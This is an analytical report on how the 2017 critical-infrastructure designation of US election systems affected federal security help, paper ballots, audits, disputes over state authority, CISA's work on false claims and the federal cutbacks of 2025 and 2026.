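By January 2020 all 50 states were working with DHS in some way, but some were wary of accepting its services. CISA wanted every state to subscribe to its continuous vulnerability scanning, though by November 2019 at most 40 had done so. White House officials counted 49 states that had accepted at least one scan before the 2016 election. A single scan is a smaller commitment than a subscription, but the figures provide no evidence that the designation made states more willing to let federal staff examine their systems.

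Some of the missing states may have had the same work done elsewhere. Georgia is the best case because its secretary of state in 2016, Brian Kemp, was a leading opponent of designation. Gabriel Sterling, a former senior official in the secretary of state's office, told Votebeat that much of Georgia's scanning goes through the state's emergency management agency. He said he had long been sceptical of CISA, especially of how it disclosed vulnerabilities, but that under Krebs and Masterson it had focused on what it could do well.

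Georgia did want federal intelligence. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who succeeded Kemp, said the state had 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in the year he was speaking, after the federal cuts. In NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, he described CISA as "another set of eyes with extended reach over the horizon". Georgia took the information that only federal agencies could supply and did much of the technical work itself. Mandatory scanning would probably have revived the 2017 fight. Election security officials in California, a Democratic state, also valued the agency, saying it had played a "critical role" since 2018, according to the Associated Press' *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

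The arrangement also left federal officials free to refuse requests for help. In August 2022 election officials from Colorado and Florida wrote to the Homeland Security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, asking for help with threats against election workers. They called themselves "a crucial part of the nation's critical infrastructure", according to ProPublica. Talks on a project to monitor such threats had already stalled, and DHS dropped the project weeks after the letter. In 2017 state officials had feared too much attention from the department. By June 2026 that fear had returned, and NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections this year* (2026) reported that the department had lost most of its election security staff.

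## Did elections become harder to disrupt, and was the designation the cause?

American elections were harder to disrupt in 2024 than in 2016, mainly because almost every vote left a paper record that officials could recount. The designation explains little of that change. States and counties bought the new voting machines, partly with grants from Congress. State rules sometimes required the purchase, and the Russian intrusions of 2016 gave every state and county a reason to hurry. The designation more plausibly explains why security testing expanded several times over after 2019, though the testing still reached only a minority of election offices.

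### What resilience means for an election

A resilient election office keeps most attackers out, notices the ones who get in, and can still produce a correct count after a failure. Recovery matters most, because the other defences will sometimes fail. Security researchers have repeatedly compromised voting machines in laboratories, usually after getting physical access to them, as DHS OIG noted in 2020.

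The federal guidelines for voting systems include a test of recovery called software independence. A system passes if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. A machine that keeps votes only in its own memory fails because there is no separate record to check its total against. A machine that scans paper ballots passes, though the paper helps only if someone checks it.

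Paper ballots don't protect a voter registration database, where recovery depends on backups and spare equipment. *Measuring the Impact of Recent Grants to Election Administrators* (Adler, Chapin and colleagues, 2024) describes North Carolina's response to a cyberattack on a county government during early voting in February 2020. The state elections board used federal grants to assemble kits of laptops, software, data connections and batteries that last up to two days, and placed them at eight sites around the state.

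### How many offices CISA tested

CISA's most basic service, a continuous scan of an office's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, grew. So did its deeper assessments, in which its staff might try to break in from outside or send fake phishing emails to employees.

| Service | 2018 to 2020 | January 2023 to late 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scanning | 40 to states, 161 to local offices (2018 to November 2019) | almost 1,000 election bodies | GAO; CISA |
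| Cybersecurity assessments | 225 (fiscal years 2019 and 2020) | over 700 | DHS OIG; CISA |
| Physical security assessments | no usable records | nearly 1,300 | DHS OIG; CISA |
| Tabletop exercises | 13 (fiscal years 2019 and 2020) | 200 | DHS OIG; CISA |

Few local election offices received the early services. If each of the 161 scanning services went to a different office, they covered 1.6 percent of the 10,300 local jurisdictions. The share is 2.5 percent using the lower count of 6,461 from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), which summarises the commission's survey of election offices. At most, five local offices had a phishing test and 44 had a remote break-in test. CISA's incident teams worked with 16 local jurisdictions and 10 states over fiscal years 2018 and 2019, and some of those visits were precautionary.

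GAO pointed out that some of the 98 percent of offices that did not use CISA's service may have had the same work done by their state's IT department or a contractor.

By 2024, about five times as many organizations were receiving scans as in 2019. Part of the growth came from new staff. CISA hired ten regional election security advisers, all former election officials, and trained some of its other experts to carry out physical assessments. In 2020, the inspector general's auditors could not tell from the agency's records whether it had done any such assessments for election offices.

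Norden describes the later totals of 700 cyber and 1,300 physical assessments as work for local jurisdictions, but his source, CISA, wrote "election stakeholders", which could include state offices and vendors. Even if every physical assessment had gone to a different local office, about 13 percent of the 10,300 offices would have had one. The country also had 95,815 polling places in 2024, many of them in schools and churches that an election office borrows for a day. Scanning reached at most a tenth of local offices, or about 15 percent using the smallest count of jurisdictions.

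### Paper records

In 2016 about 82 percent of votes had a paper record, meaning a ballot the voter marked by hand or one a machine printed for the voter to check. The share rose to 93 percent in 2020, according to a Brennan Center estimate quoted by Election Law Blog. The Brennan Center expected about 98 percent in 2024. Other figures for 2024 are similar, though they measure different things. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said more than 97 percent of registered voters lived in places that provide a paper record, according to CyberScoop's *Trump issues executive order seeking greater federal control of elections*. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025) found that over 98 percent of jurisdictions used equipment with paper ballots or an auditable paper trail.

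New machines account for most, but not all, of the change. Many more people voted by mail during the pandemic in 2020, and mail ballots are paper, so the share rose even in places that still owned paperless machines.

The Brennan Center recounts that Georgia replaced its paperless voting machines before the 2020 election and, when the presidential result was disputed, counted every paper ballot by hand and confirmed the outcome. The old machines left no paper ballots to count, so a recount could only have repeated the computers' total.

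Louisiana shows the limits of federal influence. As of September 2026 it was the only state still using electronic voting machines with no paper trail. By late 2024, nearly eight years after election systems were designated critical infrastructure, it had federal grant money set aside for new machines but had not signed a contract, according to Adler and colleagues.

### Audits

After an election, officials in most states compare a sample of the paper ballots with the machine totals. According to the MIT Election Lab, fewer than 25 states required such an audit in 2008, 34 did in 2016 and 44 did in 2020. The lab now lists Nebraska as the only state without a legal requirement. The pace of adoption roughly doubled after 2016, but states were already adding these requirements before the designation.

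Most states audit a fixed share of machines or precincts, which can be far more than necessary in a landslide and too little in a close race. Seven states instead require a risk-limiting audit, which continues until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough. Officials first choose a risk limit, the highest chance they will accept that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result.

In BRAVO, a common audit method, auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the machines reported a win by 55 percent to 45. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.1 (0.55 divided by 0.5), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a risk limit of 10 percent, the audit stops when the score reaches 10. If the machines were right, the audit takes about 470 ballots on average, whether the state has one million voters or ten million.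 At 51 to 49, it takes about 11,600. If the score never reaches 10, officials count every ballot by hand.

The number of states that audit their elections somewhat overstates the country's ability to recover. Critics quoted in CTVotersCount's *New report faults post-election audits in swing states* argue that Georgia, Pennsylvania and Nevada claim to run risk-limiting audits but do not meet the requirements. In 2024 Pennsylvania ran its version only on the state treasurer's race, so that audit did not check the presidential result.

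### The bomb threats of 2024

The bomb threats against polling places in 2024 tested how well elections could recover from a disruption that involved no hacking. CISA reported hoax threats in at least four states, and Easterly called the day's disruptions "minor". In Georgia, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said the threats had no effect on turnout. ABC News' *Georgia sees record turnout despite bomb threats* (2024) reported that a record 1.22 million people voted in the state that day.

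A statewide turnout record is weak evidence, because it could easily hide a loss of voters at the polling places that received threats. Comparing turnout at those places with turnout at similar ones nearby would be a better test.

Early voting, which federal security programmes did not provide, also protected Georgia. Some 4 million people, about three-quarters of the state's total, had voted early, so the threats could affect only the remaining quarter. Nationally, 37 percent of voters cast their ballots in person on Election Day. Early and mail voting operate under state laws, which states adopted mostly for convenience. ABC News' *Officials extend voting hours at some sites following delays* (2024) reports that on the same day officials also extended voting hours at some sites after delays, and Milwaukee decided to recount about 31,000 absentee ballots by machine. The recount delayed Milwaukee's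 result but did not put it in doubt, because the ballots were on paper.

CISA's physical assessments and exercises may well have helped offices prepare for the threats. But its published totals are not broken down by place, so they cannot be matched to the polling places that received the threats.

### How many states had help before the designation

Most states had asked DHS for help before elections became critical infrastructure. Johnson told a Senate committee on 27 September 2016 that 18 states had done so, according to Route Fifty's *18 states ask DHS for help securing voting systems* (2016). Two weeks later, 33 state agencies and 11 county or local ones had asked, according to Intelligence Community News' *Update by Secretary Johnson on DHS election cybersecurity services*. All but one state had accepted at least a scan by Election Day, according to the White House cybersecurity coordinator.

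That last count may be slightly too high. In the Georgia Secretary of State's *Letter to Jeh Johnson* (2016), written a month after the election, Brian Kemp described Georgia as one of a "few states" that had not sought the scans or break-in tests, which implies that others hadn't either. Still, the number of states seeking help rose from 18 to nearly all in about six weeks, with no change in the legal status of elections. The news about Russian hacking is the obvious explanation.

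So the designation did not bring the states to DHS. It may have mattered more for counties and towns, since only 11 local agencies had approached the department by October 2016 and hundreds were using its services by 2024. The designation gave election offices priority and gave the department a reason to keep visiting them after the alarm of 2016 had faded. Without it, DHS would probably have kept helping states that asked but done less to seek out local offices that hadn't. Congress also contributed by creating CISA in 2018 and funding it, and the available figures don't show how much of the growth came from each.

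### Grants and state laws

Between 2018 and 2024 Congress provided $1.01 billion in election security grants, mostly in 2018 ($380 million) and 2020 ($425 million). The first round followed reports of foreign interference in the 2016 election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Administration*. The intrusions are enough to explain both the designation and the grants. The Brennan Center notes that the money came after the designation, but that timing doesn't show that the designation led to the funding.

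Congress also steered the spending. The statements that accompanied the 2018 and 2020 grants highlighted particular security measures, including voting systems with paper records, and the Congressional Research Service found that states initially planned to spend much of the money on those measures. From 2020 to 2023, states spent about $204 million of the grants on cybersecurity, $138 million on voting equipment, $132 million on voting processes and just over $6 million on audits.

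Every election official Adler and colleagues interviewed said the grants had paid for improvements that might not otherwise have happened. But these officials had received the money, and the study was done for the Election Assistance Commission, which distributes it. The study also has no comparison group, and a simple one is impossible because all 50 states got grants.

Running elections costs roughly $4 billion to $6 billion in a normal year, so the security grants covered about 3 percent of the cost over those seven years. States were also slow to spend the grants. By the end of March 2025 they had used about $700 million of the $1.07 billion then available with interest, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The remaining third could not have affected the 2024 election. Officials said they could not count on regular funding and saved up for large purchases. Maine took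 four years to negotiate and approve a $1.8 million contract for a voter registration system.

States had their own money and rules for replacing voting machines. Ohio approved $114.5 million for new machines ahead of the 2020 election, nearly as much as all the states together spent on equipment from the federal grants between 2020 and 2023. California ordered its counties to replace old machines by March 2020, and North Dakota spent $11 million on new ones. These examples come from another Brennan Center analysis, which found that nearly half of the states with paperless machines in 2016 were on course to replace them by 2020.

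The designation contributed at most indirectly to the move to paper. The coordinating council it created advised states on spending the 2018 grants, and CISA staff promoted audits and paper. But legislatures and county boards made the decisions, and many of them had worried about paperless machines for years.

### Why a clean record proves little

No cyberattack is known to have changed a vote count in the federal elections of 2018, 2020, 2022 or 2024. The same was true in 2016, before the designation and before most of the new machines were in use, so this record is not evidence that the designation worked.

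Four elections are also too few to show that elections became harder to disrupt. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of being successfully attacked, the country would still get through all four unharmed about 6 percent of the time. The clean record rules out only very bad odds, and nobody thought the odds were that bad. It also leaves out any undetected attacks and doesn't show whether a capable government seriously tried. Stirring up doubt may have served Russia's aim well enough in 2016.

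The day after the 2024 election, Easterly said that election infrastructure had "never been more secure", The 19th (2024) reported. The figures on paper records support her claim, but they are much weaker evidence that CISA, the agency she ran, contributed to the improvement. CISA's own goals did not measure its contribution either. In 2020 it was tracking how much outreach it did, how many products it delivered within 60 days of a request, and whether all 50 states had subscribed to its scans, according to DHS OIG. It could have met all of these targets without making any election office harder to break into.

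### What would count as evidence

A useful study would compare offices that used CISA's services with similar offices that did not, on outcomes that better security should improve. These could include how long a known software flaw goes unfixed, how many staff click on a fake phishing email, and how quickly an office notices an intruder. GAO, the inspector general and Adler and colleagues did not make this comparison.

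Offices choose whether to sign up, so comparing those that did with those that didn't can be misleading. Georgia turned down the federal scans in 2016 because, Kemp wrote, it already had the measures DHS was suggesting and paid a private security firm to monitor its systems. Comparing Georgia with a state that accepted the scans because it had no protection of its own would make the scans look harmful. A comparison can also make federal help look more effective than it is, since a county with a keen IT manager is more likely both to ask for a test and to be secure without one.

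CISA's backlog offers a way around this problem. Many offices asked for an assessment and then waited, some for more than a year. Because all of them had chosen to ask, comparing the offices already assessed with those still waiting would be much fairer. This would work only if CISA was not serving the offices at greatest risk first. RAND found that the agency had no method for ranking jurisdictions by risk, which supports that assumption.

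The records may not be good enough, at least for the early years. CISA gave the inspector general's auditors records of 121 cybersecurity assessments, but 42 had no usable request date. The agency did not formalise its tracking until May 2019.

The problem is wider than elections. *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System (2025)* points out that no federal office has the specific job of measuring security outcomes and comparing them with the controls in place. It proposes a Bureau of Cyber Public Health Statistics, modelled on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's tracking of illness. Such a bureau could have used CISA's weekly scans, which by 2024 covered almost 1,000 election bodies, to see whether offices fixed their flaws faster the longer they took part. The federal cuts of 2025 also make it possible to compare states that replaced the lost services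 with states that did not.

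## What political costs came while the system was running?

The designation set off a fight over federal power that state officials began in 2016 and had mostly dropped by 2020. A later fight over free speech did CISA more harm. It grew out of DHS's work countering false claims about elections, which began in 2018 and was not among the changes Johnson announced when he designated election systems.

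### The fear of a federal takeover

Three days after the announcement, the National Association of Secretaries of State called the designation "legally and historically unprecedented". NASS (2017) argued that federal and state officials had shared threat information throughout 2016, so it was unclear why they needed a designation to continue. That was a fair point, since DHS had helped nearly every state by Election Day.

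Brian Kemp, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, had opposed designating election systems as critical infrastructure since DHS first raised the idea in the summer of 2016. He called it a "blatant overreach" that moved the federal government "one step closer to controlling the elections process", according to Route Fifty's *Election systems get ‘critical infrastructure’ designation*.

Christy McCormick, a Republican on the Election Assistance Commission, made the fullest case against the designation. In *Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick* (2017), she doubted that participation was really voluntary, because a state that declined would not get DHS's information about threats to its own systems. She also asked whether a state that joined could limit what DHS saw, or later ask the department to leave.

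She also objected to putting election security under a department that the president controls. Congress had made her own commission bipartisan and given it no power to regulate. "Pick which party you want driving the security of our elections," she wrote. She expected the new councils to meet out of public view, which the law allowed, and warned of new reporting duties and of lawsuits against states that ignored DHS's advice. She also complained that DHS had promised a public comment period and never held one.

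McCormick's claims about 2016 were weaker. She called the finding that Russian intelligence had got into state or local election boards "patently untrue" and said DHS officials had told her commission it was a mistake. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later documented the breach in Illinois.

Alex Padilla, California's Democratic secretary of state, said he understood the limits Johnson had described, but that it was "unclear if the incoming administration will abide" by them. In *Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2017), he urged senators to question John Kelly, Trump's nominee for Homeland Security secretary, about this. Johnson had two weeks left in office and could not bind his successors.

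Several security experts thought the fears were overblown. In the article Route Fifty carried, Frank Cilluffo, who ran a homeland security centre at George Washington University, called the designation "more of a bureaucratic enabler" than a power grab. Ann Barron-DiCamillo, a former head of the federal computer emergency team, said it removed a practical obstacle, because election systems had not been part of the state infrastructure that DHS was set up to help. That obstacle cannot have been large, since DHS had already helped many states.

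### Georgia's hacking charge

Kemp soon accused DHS of trying to break into his office's network. On 15 November 2016 a private security firm working for Georgia had detected traffic on the secretary of state's network from an internet address belonging to DHS. Kemp wrote to Johnson the next month, pointing out that his office had never agreed to let DHS scan or test its network, according to MeriTalk.

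Johnson replied on 12 December that a contractor at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center, a DHS body based in Georgia, had used the computer. Fox News reported that the contractor had been checking whether people held certain professional licences. Kemp was not satisfied and asked President-elect Trump for an investigation, adding nine earlier incidents dating back to February 2016. A House committee forwarded the complaint to DHS's inspector general, John Roth, who told Kemp in January 2017 that he was investigating all ten incidents.

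Roth's investigators recreated what the contractor had done. The contractor had looked up security guards' weapons licences in a public database on Kemp's website and copied the results into a spreadsheet. HSToday reported that Microsoft software then exchanged automatic messages with the site, and Georgia mistook this traffic for an attack. Roth did not substantiate the charge. WABE's *Federal Review Debunks Georgia Election Hack Accusation* reports that he found the other nine incidents were also "normal and appropriate" use of the site.

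Roth released his findings in late June 2017. By then, the accusation that the department had hacked a state had lasted more than six months, while the department was asking states to accept its security scans.

A similar episode occurred in November 2018, when Kemp was running for governor while still in charge of Georgia's elections. Days before the vote, his office accused Democrats of trying to hack the state's voter registration site. ProPublica reported that the Georgia Bureau of Investigation had traced the suspicious scans to DHS. Kemp's spokeswoman kept describing a "failed cyber intrusion", but the state attorney general closed the case without finding evidence to justify a prosecution.

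### How far Johnson's promise held

Until 2024, Johnson's promise of no federal takeover mostly held. That July, NASS (2024) described its members' work with CISA as a "well-functioning voluntary partnership" that respected state authority.

But NASS was writing to object to CISA's draft rule under CIRCIA, which would require election offices to report suspected breaches within 72 hours. The rule covered them because their systems were critical infrastructure, Newsday reported. NASS argued that filling in the form would take several people many hours while they were trying to stop an attack. It also worried that hackers might steal the reports CISA collected, which would describe the defences and weaknesses of every organisation that had suffered a breach. NASS asked CISA to make reporting voluntary for state and local governments, or to let them report to the EI-ISAC and choose whether to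 pass the report on.

Deidre Henderson, Utah's lieutenant governor, called the rule "an overreach". Michael Adams, Kentucky's secretary of state, praised CISA's help but said the rule could "undo all the good they've done with their relationship building". Easterly, CISA's director, promised to take the comments into account. She said CISA was meant to be largely voluntary, which she called "our magic".

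So McCormick was partly right about reporting duties, seven years in advance. The threat to the states was modest, though, because CIRCIA exempts state and local governments from enforcement penalties and the rule was not final when the Biden administration ended. The designation was also probably not the only reason the draft rule covered election offices. NASS asked whether the rule's election clause could cover offices serving fewer than 50,000 people, which suggests that the draft already covered larger governments regardless of their function.

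### From protecting systems to correcting claims

The designation did not cover propaganda, but officials soon began treating false claims about election systems as a threat to those systems. In 2018 Kirstjen Nielsen, Trump's second Homeland Security secretary, set up the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force. It drew its staff from DHS's election security team and intelligence office, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022).

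Some of this work was public education. CISA published graphic novels and factsheets about how influence campaigns work. Before the 2020 election, it launched a web page called Rumor vs. Reality, which listed common false claims about the election and explained what was wrong with them. The page contained no requests to remove content.

CISA also started telling social media companies about particular posts, a practice its staff called switchboarding. Election officials emailed CISA posts that seemed false, such as ones about how to vote by mail, and CISA forwarded them to the platform, which decided whether they broke its rules. In one case in 2020, a Maryland election official sent several tweets about mail-in ballots to Brian Scully, who ran the work at CISA. Scully forwarded them to Twitter, which replied that it would "escalate" them and later acted against them.

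CISA attached a disclaimer to these emails, stating that it was making no recommendation about the post and would take no action for or against a company because of the company's decision.

The programme was set up to deal with Russian propaganda, but it mostly handled posts by Americans. Staff on the task force, which had "foreign" in its name, reviewed posts without separating foreign content from domestic. Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in November 2020 that "almost all" of that election's false claims were domestic.

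CISA also encouraged outside researchers to do similar work. Student interns at CISA had noticed that most election offices lacked the staff to monitor social media and suggested that researchers do it. Stanford and the University of Washington formed the Election Integrity Partnership in the summer of 2020, after consulting CISA. The partnership sent platforms more than 600 reports in the two months before the election, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*.

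### The firing of Chris Krebs

After the 2020 election, President Trump and his allies claimed that voting machines had deleted votes or switched them to Joe Biden. CISA rebutted such claims on its Rumor vs. Reality page. On 12 November the leaders of the election subsector's two coordinating councils said in a joint statement that the election was "the most secure in American history" and that there was no evidence that any voting system had lost or changed votes. On 17 November Trump announced on Twitter that he had dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs, and called Krebs's statement on the election's security "highly inaccurate".

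Krebs was dismissed in a dispute over whether voting machines had worked, which had little to do with switchboarding and fell squarely within the job Johnson had given DHS. An agency that helps secure voting machines will be asked whether they were secure, and a president who dislikes the answer can fire its director. Before 2025, Krebs's removal was the clearest evidence for McCormick's warning that the party in the White House would control election security.

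### A wider remit and the Disinformation Governance Board

In January 2021 CISA turned the task force into a team of 15 full- and part-time staff covering false and misleading information of all kinds, including about COVID-19 and 5G phone networks. Within weeks Brandon Wales, who had replaced Krebs as acting director, said the work on election falsehoods had been "controversial" among election officials. He said CISA was trying to "get back to basics", according to GigaLaw's *Cybersecurity Agency Reconsiders Role in Fighting Election Misinformation*.

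Easterly, who became director that summer, took a broader view. In November 2021 she said that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure", meaning people's ability to tell true from false. The term had no legal basis. When lawyers later asked Scully under oath whether critical infrastructure included cognitive infrastructure, he answered, "not through national policy".

In April 2022 Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Homeland Security secretary, told Congress that DHS had set up a Disinformation Governance Board. CyberScoop reported that the board had no power to censor anyone and that its membership resembled that of many other federal advisory boards. Republicans called it a "Ministry of Truth", and civil liberties groups of differing politics also objected. DHS paused the board about three weeks after the announcement and later disbanded it.

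The board was a department-wide project, not part of the election subsector, but its failure hurt election officials. The uproar started DHS's wider retreat from the subject, according to a ProPublica investigation excerpted on Election Law Blog. During that retreat, DHS dropped its project on threats to election workers.

### The lawsuit

On 5 May 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies, and five social media users later joined them. They argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms to suppress lawful speech. Most of the case was about COVID-19 and the White House, but it also covered the FBI's and CISA's work on elections. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred the agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech.

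The Fifth Circuit changed its mind about CISA within a month. On 8 September 2023 it left CISA out of the injunction because the evidence showed only that the agency had tried to persuade platforms. On 3 October, in a revised opinion in *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), it found that CISA had probably "significantly encouraged" the platforms' decisions and so violated the First Amendment. Techdirt's *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023) quotes the two contradictory paragraphs. Both opinions rested on the same evidence, so the legal question was evidently close.

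In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the injunction by six votes to three. The majority held in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the officials they were suing were likely to harm them in future. Only one plaintiff, the website owner Jim Hoft, had a claim that involved CISA. A CISA spreadsheet listed an article from his site, but it showed that the Election Integrity Partnership had reported the article to Twitter, and it didn't show whether Twitter had removed anything. CISA had stopped switchboarding by then, and the government told the court that it would not resume for the 2024 election.

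The justices did not decide whether switchboarding was constitutional.

### The best arguments on each side

Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee made the critics' fullest case, and their strongest argument is legal. The legal definition of critical infrastructure depends on the harm that losing a system would cause. A false post may change how someone votes, but the voting machines and databases still work. Scully had testified that false claims could threaten infrastructure indirectly, for example by damaging reputations. By that reasoning, almost any speech could fall within CISA's remit. In January 2024 the committee asked DHS which statute authorised the work, and four months later DHS replied without citing one.

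The critics also argue that CISA's disclaimers meant little. Scully acknowledged that CISA expected the platforms to apply their rules to the posts it forwarded, and that the platforms would not otherwise have acted on those posts. A company may find it hard to ignore an email from a federal security agency, even one with a disclaimer.

House Republicans went further in a June 2023 report, calling CISA a "domestic intelligence and speech-police agency", according to The Washington Times (2023). The evidence does not support that, because the platforms made the decisions and no penalty for ignoring CISA has come to light. In their report, Senate Republicans blame the Biden administration, but Trump's appointees set up the task force and oversaw the switchboarding in 2020.

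Defenders say officials should be free to give companies facts. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press argued that the government should even be encouraged to do so when election integrity or foreign interference is at stake. The Supreme Court majority gave this side some support, noting that platforms had removed similar posts before federal officials got involved and had several times told the White House that a post did not break their rules.

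The defence is strongest for posts that give the wrong date or place for voting. A county clerk knows the correct details and Twitter does not, and a voter who believes the post may lose the chance to vote. The defence is much weaker for posts that allege fraud or criticise mail voting, because those are political arguments even when they are false. How bad switchboarding was depends largely on how many posts were of each kind. CISA kept a log of what it forwarded but did not give it to the Senate committee, so the split isn't publicly known.

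### What CISA stopped after 2022

CISA stopped switchboarding before the 2022 midterms, though it still met with platforms that year. After the election it also stopped working with them on disinformation. In March 2023 Easterly told Congress that "we don't flag anything to social media organizations at all". Critics contrasted this with DHS OIG's finding that CISA had started notifying platforms in 2018, but her statement was in the present tense and was true by then.

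CISA never told the auditors why it had stopped talking to the platforms. A senior official said only that the agency had adjusted to the "evolution of the disinformation mission". The lawsuit is an obvious explanation, but in September 2024 the auditors also blamed DHS for giving CISA too little guidance. DHS OIG had similarly found in 2022 that the department had no department-wide strategy on disinformation. The department's leadership kept changing, and CISA staff were waiting for instructions.

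DHS agreed to write a strategy. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, DHS satisfied the auditors with a memo announcing an Emerging Technology Group, but then did not set up the group. So CISA's staff had little guidance from their superiors on how far to go in 2020 or what they could safely keep doing in 2022.

The Justice Department's inspector general found in July 2024 that the department and the FBI also lacked a specific policy on sharing information about foreign influence with social media companies (DOJ OIG, 2024). The FBI's contacts with platforms did not depend on the designation, so the designation can't explain the missing policy.

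After the Supreme Court's ruling, CISA resumed contact with the platforms but no longer tried to influence what they removed. It kept the Rumor vs. Reality page and still directed the public to state and local officials for accurate information. Some of its staff thought this was too little, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the Senate intelligence committee, pressed Easterly to do more. Most of the state and local officials the auditors interviewed named disinformation as the top threat to their elections that year.

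### Which costs came from the designation

The states' mistrust came from both the designation itself and the way Johnson made it, over the objections of many election officials and in the last days of an administration. This mistrust slowed the system's start for about two years, but most states were satisfied with CISA by 2020. The designation is also partly responsible for the burden of the reporting rule, because it gave Congress and CISA an existing category to attach duties to.

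The fight over speech came mainly from the added task. The White House and the public health agencies were sued in the same case over COVID-19, and the FBI over elections, though none of them was acting under the election designation. Without the designation, the fight over government contacts with social media companies would still have happened, but CISA might have stayed out of it. The designation had given CISA its working relationship with the officials who sent in the posts, as well as the phrase "critical infrastructure", which Easterly then stretched.

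Krebs's dismissal was tied partly to an added task, correcting rumours, and partly to the original work of judging whether the voting systems had been secure. The joint statement also came from councils that existed because of the designation.

The free-speech dispute over CISA's work on false claims also put its ordinary security work at risk, because the same agency and some of the same staff did both. The Senate committee itself described protecting infrastructure from cyber and physical threats as CISA's proper job. But the review that CISA's acting director ordered in February 2025 covered every position and programme that touched election security, not only the work on false claims, CBS News reported.

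## What happened when federal priorities changed in 2025?

The Trump administration ended most federal help with election security in 2025 but left the designation in place. States with money and staff replaced much of what they lost, though many small offices could not. State officials say they have no substitute for federal intelligence briefings. DHS officials also began using the language of critical infrastructure to pressure states over voter rolls and ballots. This was closer to the takeover that secretaries of state had feared in 2017 than anything DHS had done since.

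### How the help ended

In early February 2025, CISA put some employees who worked on elections on leave. NPR (2025) reported on 11 February that others were still doing election work and that it was unclear whether CISA would put them on leave too. Bridget Bean, the acting director, paused all of the agency's election activities for a review. CISA never published the review, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), and it later abolished the posts of its regional election security advisers.

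Votebeat's *Election officials face limited options as federal security resources fall away* reported that on 3 March 2025 CISA emailed election officials to say it was ending all funding for the EI-ISAC. On 7 March Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security secretary, answered a worried letter from state officials, assuring them that election offices could still use CISA's security advisers, assessments and tabletop exercises, as well as the MS-ISAC, the older centre for state and local governments. Four days later CISA announced heavy cuts to the MS-ISAC.

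The cuts totalled $10 million. The Center for Internet Security, which ran both centres, had received $27 million in federal money in fiscal year 2024, so it could temporarily keep some services going, including the Albert sensors. But according to Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?*, federal funding for the MS-ISAC stopped completely on 30 September. Noem had given her assurance about that centre less than seven months earlier.

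DHS also ended CIPAC in March 2025. This saved little money, but it removed the exemption from open-meeting rules that had let the election subsector's two councils meet federal officials in private. DHS did not set up the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, until July 2026, about four months before the midterms. In the meantime, a joint effort like the one that produced guidance on mail voting in spring 2020 would have had to follow those rules, find another exemption or go ahead without federal advice.

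Job cuts continued across all of CISA. In July 2025 Morelle and Padilla (2025), the senior Democrats on the congressional committees that oversee elections, wrote to the agency about reports that it planned to cut about 1,300 staff. By October 2026 more than 1,000 people had left, about a third of the agency. President Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs.

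The Center for Internet Security responded by introducing paid membership in June 2025 for services that had been free, with one price for a whole state and a lower one for a single organisation. John Gilligan, who runs the centre, told Governing that "we have not turned anything off". He said the centre was covering the cost of critical services for those who had not yet paid, which he expected to be temporary.

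### The reasons the administration gave

CISA said the work was "duplicative" and no longer matched the department's priorities, but a spokesperson declined to tell Votebeat what it duplicated. The claim had some basis, because the same nonprofit ran both the EI-ISAC and the MS-ISAC, and both sent out threat warnings. Duplication could reasonably explain closing the EI-ISAC and moving its members to the MS-ISAC, which is what Noem's letter implied. It doesn't explain why CISA then stopped paying for the MS-ISAC too.

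Bean gave the change of priorities as the reason in a memo to staff, writing that CISA had to "rescope" its election work to concentrate on its "cyber and physical security mission", according to NOTUS. By 2026 a DHS spokesperson had blamed the Biden administration for a "ballooning budget" that hid "censorship, branding, and electioneering". These complaints concern CISA's contacts with social media companies, which it had already stopped or sharply limited before the cuts. Yet much of what CISA withdrew was cyber and physical security work, including break-in tests, exercises, and the advisers who arranged inspections of polling places.

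The administration's official reasons for the cuts did not include the 2020 election. CISA had contradicted Trump's claims that he lost that election because of fraud, and he had fired its director over it. Without the review or internal records, nobody outside the administration can tell how much this dispute influenced the cuts, but it fits their pattern better than the official explanation of duplicated work does.

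### What the designation could not protect

Nobody revoked the designation. In June 2026 House Democrats still described CISA as the lead agency for the election subsector, but accused it of having "ceased fulfilling" its duties. They had no quick way to make CISA perform those duties, so they sent the Homeland Security secretary ten questions to answer by a deadline.

Revoking the designation would have saved the administration almost nothing, because the designation had never required DHS to spend anything. It let the department give election offices priority for help, but that priority meant little once the department stopped offering the help. A county clerk whose request for a scan went unanswered had no right to one under the designation.

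Congress's stronger tool was the budget. The administration had asked for no money for CISA's dedicated election work in fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Congress rejected the 2026 request and in April 2026 gave CISA $39.61 million to "continue Election Security Program activities funded in fiscal year 2024", specifically mentioning the EI-ISAC and advisers in every region.

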